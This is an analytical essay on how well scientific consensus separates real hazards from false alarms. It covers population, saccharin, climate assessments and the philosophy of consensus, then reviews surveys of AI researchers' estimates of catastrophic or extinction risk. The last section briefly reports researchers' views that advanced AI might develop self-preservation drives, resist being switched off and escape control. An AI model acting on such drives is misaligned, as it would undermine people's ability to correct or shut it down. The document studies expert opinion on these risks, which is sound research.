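The National Academy of Sciences was much more definite about population. *Rapid Population Growth* (1971) concluded that fast growth held down incomes in poor countries, worsened inequality and strained schools, health services and food supplies. It urged governments to help reduce birth rates. The populations of many developing countries were then growing by 2 to 3% a year, fast enough to double in 23 to 35 years.

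Over the next fifteen years incomes rose in many of these countries, new crop varieties raised harvests, and economists who compared countries found little correlation between population growth and growth in income per person. In 1986 a working group of the Academy's National Research Council published *Population Growth and Economic Development*. It found that slower population growth would still benefit most developing countries, but that the benefit was smaller and less certain than the 1971 report had implied. The effect of population growth depended largely on how well markets and governments worked. Where markets work well, for example, the price of a scarce resource rises, and people use less of it or find substitutes.

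The Academy therefore still considered population growth harmful, but changed its estimate of how harmful. Politics had also changed. At a United Nations conference in 1984, the Reagan administration had called population growth "a neutral phenomenon". The working group did not go that far, which suggests it was not simply following the government. The choice of experts may also have mattered, since economists were generally more optimistic about population growth than ecologists.

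The Himalayan claim was an error in one part of a much larger assessment. In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the effects of climate change rated the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciologists considered this physically impossible because ice hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that quickly. The volume cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one scientist's speculation. The date may also have come partly from a 1996 report, which projected that most of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by 2350.

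Reviewers had questioned the estimate before publication, but the authors kept it. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence. The estimate was deep in a regional chapter, which governments had not reviewed line by line as they do the summary. It did not appear in the IPCC's volume on physical science, which had different authors. The mistake showed that a claim can appear in an IPCC report without a consensus behind it, but it did not affect the evidence that humans are warming the planet.

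### A search for false alarms

These cases are famous because they were reversed, so they don't show how common reversals are. Hansen and Tickner made a more systematic search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. They collected 88 cases, mostly from a few books and articles, that critics had described as needless regulation or unfounded scares, and checked each against later scientific reviews.

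They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. A regulator must have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given scientists at least "high confidence", starting at 67%, that the risk did not exist. Their full list divides as follows:

| Judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
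| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

The four genuine false positives were saccharin, the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, slow US approval of irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between".

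The 88 cases are accusations by critics, not a sample of all official warnings, so the figures do not show that 4 in 88 official warnings are false. Critics presumably chose the weakest warnings, which should make false alarms more common on the list than among warnings generally. But they also included ozone loss, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

The definition, however, tends to lower the count of false alarms. Scientists find it much harder to show that something is harmless than that it is harmful, and when Hansen and Tickner wrote, IARC had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" group. Many false alarms could therefore remain among the 32 undecided cases, which include power lines and mobile phones. If we set aside the 24 cases in the three other categories, false positives make up 6% of the remaining 64 if none of the undecided cases are false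 alarms, and 56% if all of them are. The definition also excludes the MMR scare, because regulators never restricted the vaccine, and would exclude the advice on peanuts and the classification of coffee, because neither imposed a rule.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the analysis for labelling highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical links as known causes. The 2013 list still describes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that they could do so.

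### How deep was the agreement?

Experts seem to have agreed less about each of the five downgraded hazards than about the findings on smoking and climate. European and American specialists disagreed about how long to keep peanuts from infants. In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences' Food and Nutrition Board saw no need for healthy Americans to limit cholesterol. IARC listed saccharin even though it rated the human evidence inadequate, and it called the human evidence on coffee limited. Economists such as Simon Kuznets had questioned the harm from population growth before the 1971 report.

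The evidence was also narrower than it was for smoking. The case against saccharin depended on one organ in one species, and the case against peanuts relied on parents' memories and indirect clues. However, nobody surveyed scientists about these hazards at the time, and dissent is easier to find now that we know the dissenters were right.

Among the downgraded hazards, swine flu came closest to having unanimous expert support. In January 1976, a virus resembling the one that caused the deadly 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford called a meeting of leading experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after reports of a rare nerve disease among those vaccinated. The experts had agreed to vaccinate without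 agreeing that an epidemic was likely. Many supported vaccination as a precaution, and Hansen and Tickner report that several considered the meeting a formality because Ford seemed to have decided already.

In an older and more serious example, most doctors believed that foul air spread cholera when John Snow challenged the idea. They were right that cholera was dangerous but wrong about its cause, so they warned people about foul air. Governments had not yet developed formal procedures for reviewing evidence, but the case shows that wide agreement alone does not guarantee a correct finding.

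### When a government reverses a finding

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases "threaten the public health and welfare of current and future generations". This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. In July 2025, under President Trump, the agency proposed to repeal it, citing, among other things, a report by five scientists the energy secretary had chosen. They argued that mainstream assessments exaggerated the harm from warming.

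The National Academies paid for their own review and published it that September. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that stronger evidence now supported it, and that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute". The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, and said it was not relying on the five scientists' report.

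Official warnings about both saccharin and greenhouse gases were later withdrawn, but only the saccharin decision followed a change in the evidence. Researchers had explained the rat tumours, and an international agency and an American one reached the same conclusion within about a year of each other. When the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, neither the National Academies nor the IPCC had changed its view that greenhouse gases cause harm. In that respect, the repeal resembles the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism.

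## How well does consensus separate real hazards from false alarms?

Ten years after the first warnings, scientific agreement did little to distinguish the famous hazards that turned out to be real from the famous false alarms. Consensus looks like an almost perfect test in hindsight, because scientists now agree about the real hazards and do not endorse the false alarms. But people have to respond to a warning long before they have that hindsight.

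### The same twelve claims at two dates

Twelve historical claims are clear enough to classify as real hazards or false alarms. The six real hazards are smoking as a cause of lung cancer, CFCs as a cause of ozone loss, greenhouse gases as the main cause of recent warming, lead from petrol, and asbestos as a cause of lung scarring and (counted separately) of lung cancer. The six false alarms are global cooling, power lines as an important cause of childhood leukaemia, the MMR vaccine as a cause of autism, saccharin and coffee (counted separately) as causes of bladder cancer, and peanuts in infancy as a cause of allergy.

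In the tables below, a claim counts as agreed if a formal scientific review has found the hazard to be real. Precautionary advice and ratings such as "possibly carcinogenic" do not count.

Judged today:

| | Real hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 6 | 0 |
| Not agreed | 0 | 6 |

Judged ten years after the first warning:

| | Real hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0 | 0 |
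| Not agreed | 6 | 6 |

The ten years start at the earliest published warning for the real hazards, and at the first official warning for coffee (1991) and peanuts (1998). If the count for the real hazards instead started at the first evidence that reviewers would have found hard to dismiss, ozone loss and asbestos scarring would move into the "agreed" row.

How strongly a lack of agreement counts against a warning depends on when agreement is measured. Today, all six real hazards have agreement and none of the six false alarms does, so a lack of agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0 and would rule a hazard out. At ten years the ratio is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. With the later starting dates it is 4/6 ÷ 6/6, or about 0.67, which would lower the probability that a hazard is real from 50% to 40%.

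A looser definition of agreement makes the test worse. If any official warning counts, the false alarms about saccharin, coffee and peanuts all pass the test at ten years, as do two real hazards, ozone loss and lung cancer from asbestos. The National Academy of Sciences accepted the mechanism of ozone loss in 1976, and Germany recognised lung cancer from asbestos as an occupational disease in 1943.

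### How the choice of cases affects the result

These twelve claims are not a random sample. Warnings become famous when disaster follows or when they prove embarrassingly wrong, and few people write about hazards that officials dealt with quickly or warnings that everyone ignored. Even if the sample were random, six out of six would be compatible with a true share as low as 54%.

The assumption of equal numbers of real hazards and false alarms is also artificial. Suppose scientists eventually endorse 90% of real hazards and 5% of false alarms. If there are 100 of each, they endorse 90 real hazards and 5 false alarms, so an endorsed warning is about 95% likely to be right. If there are 10 real hazards and 200 false alarms, they endorse 9 real hazards and 10 false alarms, so an endorsed warning is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Nobody has counted all the warnings scientists have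 made, so nobody knows which example is closer to the truth.

More seriously, the table is partly circular, because most people learn from scientists whether a warning was right. If scientists still reject a real hazard, the table would list it as a false alarm or omit it. Someone compiling the table in 1950 would probably have listed leaded petrol as a false alarm, because American and British committees had cleared it.

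The circularity is less serious when a decisive test exists, as it did for the ozone hole and peanuts. Researchers can also compare old forecasts with later measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected in 1996 that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over thirty years, and it rose by 9. Coffee and power lines are harder to judge because the verdict depends on how reviewers weighed many studies of small effects.

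### Agreement and independence

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller takes this point from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who imagines a group that blindly follows a guru. If the followers would repeat whatever the guru said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion.

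The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how much independent opinions can add. Suppose each of three experts has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that one expert's mistake makes the others no more likely to err. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The majority therefore has a 78% chance of being right, and the chance grows with the number of experts. But if each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse:

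| Number of experts | Majority right if each is 70% reliable | Majority right if each is 40% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 2% |

The table assumes that the experts are completely independent, which is rare. If there is a 10% chance that they are all relying on the same misleading data, the majority cannot be right more than 90% of the time, however many experts there are. Before 1985, for example, the ozone reviewers relied on models that all left out reactions on cloud particles. Miller notes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that in real cases it is unclear when experts are independent or reliable enough for Condorcet's result to apply.

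Complete independence among scientists would not be desirable anyway, because they catch one another's mistakes by talking and divide up work that no individual could do alone. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker therefore looks for independence between groups instead of individuals. He thinks knowledge best explains a consensus if nobody coerced the members, the community is large, and no group within it has some other reason to agree, such as a shared ideology.

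Miller objects that different groups can make the same mistake for different reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An eminent researcher had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids taken for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to show that the consensus was wrong.

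### When to trust a consensus

Miller proposes three conditions that make a consensus more likely to reflect knowledge:

1. **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. A 1994 United Nations conference on population failed this condition, according to one study, because delegates agreed on phrases such as "women's empowerment" while interpreting them differently.
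2. **Converging evidence.** Several kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in ways that might otherwise bias them, such as their sex, nationality or source of funding.

To show that converging evidence is not enough, Miller imagines a consensus that secondhand smoke does not cause lung cancer. Many kinds of studies support it, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund them all. The history of leaded petrol is similar, because industry controlled the research for decades.

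The case against smoking also met the condition of converging evidence much better than the case against saccharin did. But it is easy to find the weak point in a consensus once you know it failed, and nobody has tested whether people using Miller's conditions could pick out the failures in advance.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disputes the need for social diversity. He accepts that a diverse group is more likely to consider all the evidence, but argues that stricter methods of weighing evidence can restrain bias without such diversity. Miller replies that even the best methods require judgement, which depends partly on a person's background.

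Naomi Oreskes, the historian who searched climate abstracts for dissent, also values diversity. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she said that five features together make science reliable: consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values. In *Why Should We Trust Science?* (2019), an extract from her book *Why Trust Science?*, she points out that the IPCC and the National Academy of Sciences deliberately choose varied panels, which scholars call the "balancing of bias".

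Oreskes's book also examines episodes in which science may have gone wrong, including eugenics and the nineteenth-century "limited energy" theory, which held that higher education was bad for women. Physics World's *A matter of trust* reports her view that powerful scientists who lacked humility were often to blame. According to Technology and Society's *BOOK REVIEW*, she sees trust as a matter of degree. The further a scientific community falls short of her ideal, the less its agreement should count.

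Miller raises a difficulty for an earlier version of Oreskes's argument, which relied on the quality of the evidence for climate change. If evidence makes a theory credible, the theory would be just as credible if most scientists rejected it, so the consensus adds nothing. That objection is fair for someone who can assess the evidence, but agreement is useful to everyone else because it indicates what the evidence shows.

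Peter Vickers, the philosopher who helped organise the survey of 20,085 scientists, goes furthest in this direction. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, advises people not to analyse the evidence at all. He argues that a claim will never be overturned if it meets two conditions:

- The relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse.
- At least 95% of that community would call the claim a scientific fact.

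Vickers states that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. This is hard to check, because nobody surveyed most past scientific communities and few were large, international and diverse. A defender of the rule could also explain away an apparent failure, such as the overturned theory of stomach ulcers, by saying that fewer than 95% of researchers would have called it a fact.

The rule is most useful for protecting settled findings from casual doubt. It cannot identify false alarms, because Vickers does not argue that a claim with less than 95% agreement is false. Warnings about all six real hazards in the tables presumably fell short of his threshold at first.

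### Can a united front hide doubt?

A committee can publish a unanimous report even when its members disagree. In 1956 the National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*, in which leading geneticists presented a common position. According to the philosopher John Beatty, whose research Miller describes, the report hid major disagreements about which doses were safe. The geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

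According to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that requiring consensus can also push experts to agree too early to protect their group's authority. Beatty adds in *Consensus* (2018) that agreement at the IPCC means nobody openly objects, which reveals little about how strongly each person agrees. IPCC rules let governments and scientists attach minority reports to a summary, but they rarely do. Hulme describes proposals to encourage such reports or let experts vote, and points out that courts and parliaments make authoritative decisions without unanimity.

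Judith Curry calls the IPCC's agreement on the causes of warming a "manufactured consensus" in *Climate change* (2012), which summarises an article she wrote with Peter Webster. She argues that the search for agreement reinforces itself, because people look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike, and because as more experts accept a claim, others give more weight to that acceptance and less to the original evidence. She also reports concerns that IPCC authors consider how a new statement would affect the panel's ability to defend its earlier ones.

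These pressures are plausible, but Curry does not show that they produced the finding that humans are warming the planet. If scientists agreed only because they had to approve a joint text, many should dissent when asked individually. Almost none of the confirmed climate experts dissented in the 2021 survey by Myers and colleagues. Surveys cannot rule out subtler pressures, such as a fear of losing colleagues' respect. But IPCC authors also state openly where they are unsure. Hulme notes that they have "low confidence" in how much thawing permafrost will add to warming.

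Curry also argues that nobody talks about a consensus when a theory is truly established. Nobody cites a consensus that the Earth orbits the Sun. But people do cite the consensus that HIV causes AIDS, because a few scientists deny it and the question affects public health. Talk of consensus can show that a claim is publicly disputed without showing that the evidence for it is weak.

### Alternatives that nobody considered

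Even scientists who speak freely can agree on a mistake if nobody has thought of the right answer. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory available to them, and that later generations have replaced it with one their predecessors had never imagined. The same could happen to theories that scientists accept today.

Part of the reply is that old theories often remain approximately true. Engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges, even though Einstein's theory replaced them. Claims about hazards are also usually narrower than theories of physics. Even if biologists completely revised their account of how cancer develops, smokers would still die of lung cancer far more often than non-smokers.

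The objection is stronger against estimates of a hazard's size, because these often depend on a model of the whole process. A model that omits part of that process can make a hazard look too small, as happened with ozone loss, or too large, as happened with saccharin. Miller thinks diverse communities are less likely to miss such possibilities because their members bring different assumptions, but no community can be sure it has considered everything.

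### Do assessments lean towards caution?

Curry thinks the IPCC is too confident about human-caused warming, but other critics think it understates the danger. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome and away from more extreme possibilities. Their main example is the panel's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100.

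Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, which reprints much of their article, explains what the projection left out. Glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had begun to flow faster into the sea, and existing models could not reproduce this. The IPCC report therefore excluded any further speeding up from its range. As a result, the top of the range was lower than in the 2001 report, even though the new observations were a reason for more concern. The summary did mention that ice sheets might contribute more, but the numbers made the uncertainty look smaller than before.

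Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), write that the IPCC authors could instead have used the models with a warning, published several rough estimates, or presented their range as a probable minimum. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several IPCC authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available.

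Brysse and colleagues believe that such decisions are part of a pattern, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They compared earlier IPCC projections with what happened:

- The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year.
- Arctic sea ice shrank in summer much faster than the models in the 2007 report had projected.
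- Temperature rose roughly in line with the second, third and fourth reports.
- The first report, in 1990, overestimated the rise in both temperature and sea level.

Their explanation is that scientists value restraint and fear raising a false alarm more than giving too weak a warning. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of spreading panic, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic holes did form in 2011.

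Brysse and colleagues argue that political attacks cannot fully explain why scientists are wary of dramatic claims, because scientists are also wary when no industry or government has an interest in the answer. In the 1980s, for example, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because they preferred gradual explanations.

Some climate scientists are not persuaded. A 2019 post on RealClimate argues that the ice sheet and Arctic ozone examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning rather than a fear of drama. On this account, reviewers leave out what they cannot calculate, so an estimate will be too low only if the missing process makes the harm worse. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard climate researcher Alexis Berg says that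 scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

The 1996 sea-level projection partly supports both sides. Its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, but according to Tulane University it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. It must therefore have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre, so part of its accuracy was luck. The ice sheets were again the part that scientists understood least.

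The evidence for a cautious bias is reasonably good for ice sheets but weak for assessments in general. It comes mostly from climate and ozone research and covers only a few projections. The Surgeon General's committee of 1964 also erred towards caution when it declined to call smoking a cause of bladder cancer. The officials who advised parents to keep peanuts from infants made the opposite mistake, but they were deciding whether to recommend a precaution that seemed harmless, while the committee was deciding whether it had enough evidence of a cause.

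If reviewers demand strong evidence before they endorse a warning, their endorsement is stronger evidence that the hazard is real. But real hazards will also go longer without official agreement, so a lack of agreement is weaker evidence against a warning.

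## What do AI researchers say about the risk of catastrophe?

In October 2023, the largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability found a median answer of a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. AI has advanced a great deal since then. Newer surveys have headline figures from 3% to 25%, but these figures measure different things.

Individual researchers are much further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists recent estimates from people who have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended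 goals, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to announce their estimates, so they may not be typical.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, invited about 20,000 people to take a survey. All of them had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

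Participants received two questions about catastrophe. For one, they had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was randomly chosen from three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

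| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the median estimate for it should not be higher than the median for all causes. It was higher, at 10% compared with 5%, but when people answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them say 10% or more. 51% said so for loss of control and 47% for all causes, a difference small enough to be chance.

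The mean answer to the question about AI advances in general was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean about 16%. Removing the two highest answers would lower the median only to 3.5%, but the mean to about 5%.

About 68% of participants thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Much of the uncertainty is therefore within individual researchers rather than between optimists and pessimists. Concern about the risk also did not mean agreeing with public fears. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a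 large extent" or "almost entirely".

### Do the questions create the worry?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and argues that such wording promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

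He has a point about the question on long-run outcomes. Someone who doubts that machines will ever surpass people at every task could give a 5% chance of disaster if machines did, and still believe the actual risk is far smaller. But the direct questions do not include that assumption, and the answers to them were no lower.

If other sceptics also declined, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers objections of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*:

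- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".
- About 95% of those who began the survey reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions.
- Half of the participants answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks before the survey mentioned extinction.
- Among people who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%.

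The median among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the overall result. But it also suggests that 5% may be the figure many researchers give for anything they consider unlikely but possible. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that those who have thought about the subject a lot give similar or somewhat higher figures.

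Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues that gives more reason for doubt. College graduates gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events, such as dying from lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might react similarly, though perhaps less strongly because they are more used to numbers.

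Grace thinks the forecasts are mainly useful for refuting the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She does not claim that they are reliable. The survey is much better evidence that some people in the field are worried than it is for any particular probability.

### The greatest worry or a probability

In the University College London (UCL) survey, only about 3% of researchers named a threat to human existence when asked "What worries you most about AI?" This does not contradict the AI Impacts results, because the UCL team did not ask for a probability. According to Karanam, the team sorted the answers by hand and valued them as evidence of researchers' current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

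In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of participants saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. Many participants who gave extinction a 5% chance would therefore probably have named something else as their greatest worry.

AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. It also complains that the UCL team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts made these points in a comparison defending its own survey, but the low response rate is still a weakness.

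In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 5% of the target group, 327 people, took part, and 36% of them agreed. Someone who put the chance at 5% could have answered either way, depending on what they took "plausibly" to mean.

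### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer more than once and see the group's earlier answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026). The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

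These figures are much higher than the AI Impacts median, even though the deadline is only five years away, because the threshold for catastrophe is far lower. The definition includes any event with the potential for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would meet the financial threshold. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe, such as a very expensive cyberattack, without thinking that human extinction is likely.

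The newspaper's headline also misreported the result as "One In Five Think" that AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% is a probability, not a share of the experts. Every expert could have given roughly that figure, or a fifth of them could have been certain and the rest could have given zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, at first made the opposite mistake with its own panel of AI experts. It asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%, and the institute presented this as the probability of the scenario. But a member could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while being sure that most would not. The institute corrected its report after critics objected, according to a comment under *Introducing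 LEAP* (2025).

### Who is asked, and who answers

Even when the questions are similar, the answers vary enormously between groups:

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 655 AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
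| 59 leaders in AI safety and related work, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 40–60% |

Superforecasters have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments and are used to estimating probabilities, but they usually know less about AI than the people who build it. The safety leaders, whose mean was 34%, know the arguments for danger best, but many chose their careers because those arguments had convinced them. The first two rows cover only literal extinction, which should also lower the answers somewhat.

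The Harvard audience had come to a public event on the subject and answered before it began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this audience and the AI authors largely to self-selection, but also mentions changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar effect among participants in a forecasting survey. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, which suggests they understood the technology but does not test their views on catastrophe.

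Surveys of published authors avoid the worst of this problem because the organisers choose whom to invite, but they cannot avoid it completely. If everyone who ignored the AI Impacts invitation thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. The biases that AI Impacts could measure were much smaller and were not all in the same direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

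Opinion also varies within the field. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and the most advanced AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the gravest risks, but company and university researchers disagreed about what would follow. The interviewers sought diverse views, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field.

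### Do the least worried know less about AI safety?

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 of them (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Survey participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, but did not estimate the probability of catastrophe. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

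Field found that participants' beliefs about AI were correlated, and he describes two distinct worldviews. In one, future AI is a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people could always switch off. In the other, it is an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself and might escape control. But the correlations could also come from a single scale of concern with most people near the middle, and the average answer to whether future AIs will be tools without goals was almost exactly neutral.

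The least worried participants also knew fewer terms from AI safety research. One such term is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of all participants had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

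Field suggests that many sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. Alternatively, researchers may read the safety literature because they are already worried. Participants may also know an idea without knowing its technical name. Just over half agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the term for the theory that predicts this.

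The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About ten participants were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They were far more worried than the others and knew the vocabulary well, so this small group could have produced much of the correlation.

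An experiment within the survey could have helped to separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, although a good explanation might have changed them more if ignorance were the main reason for scepticism. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and one short text can teach only a little about a field. The AI Impacts survey is more informative on this point because it is much larger. In that survey, people who had thought little about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else.

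### Has opinion moved since 2023?

AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions several times, which makes its survey the best guide to change before 2024:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
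| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In 2023 the organisers invited researchers who had published in any of six journals and conferences instead of two, but those from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the rest. In a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers, by Zhang and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. Estimates of the danger therefore did not rise steadily, although many more researchers came to want work on safety.

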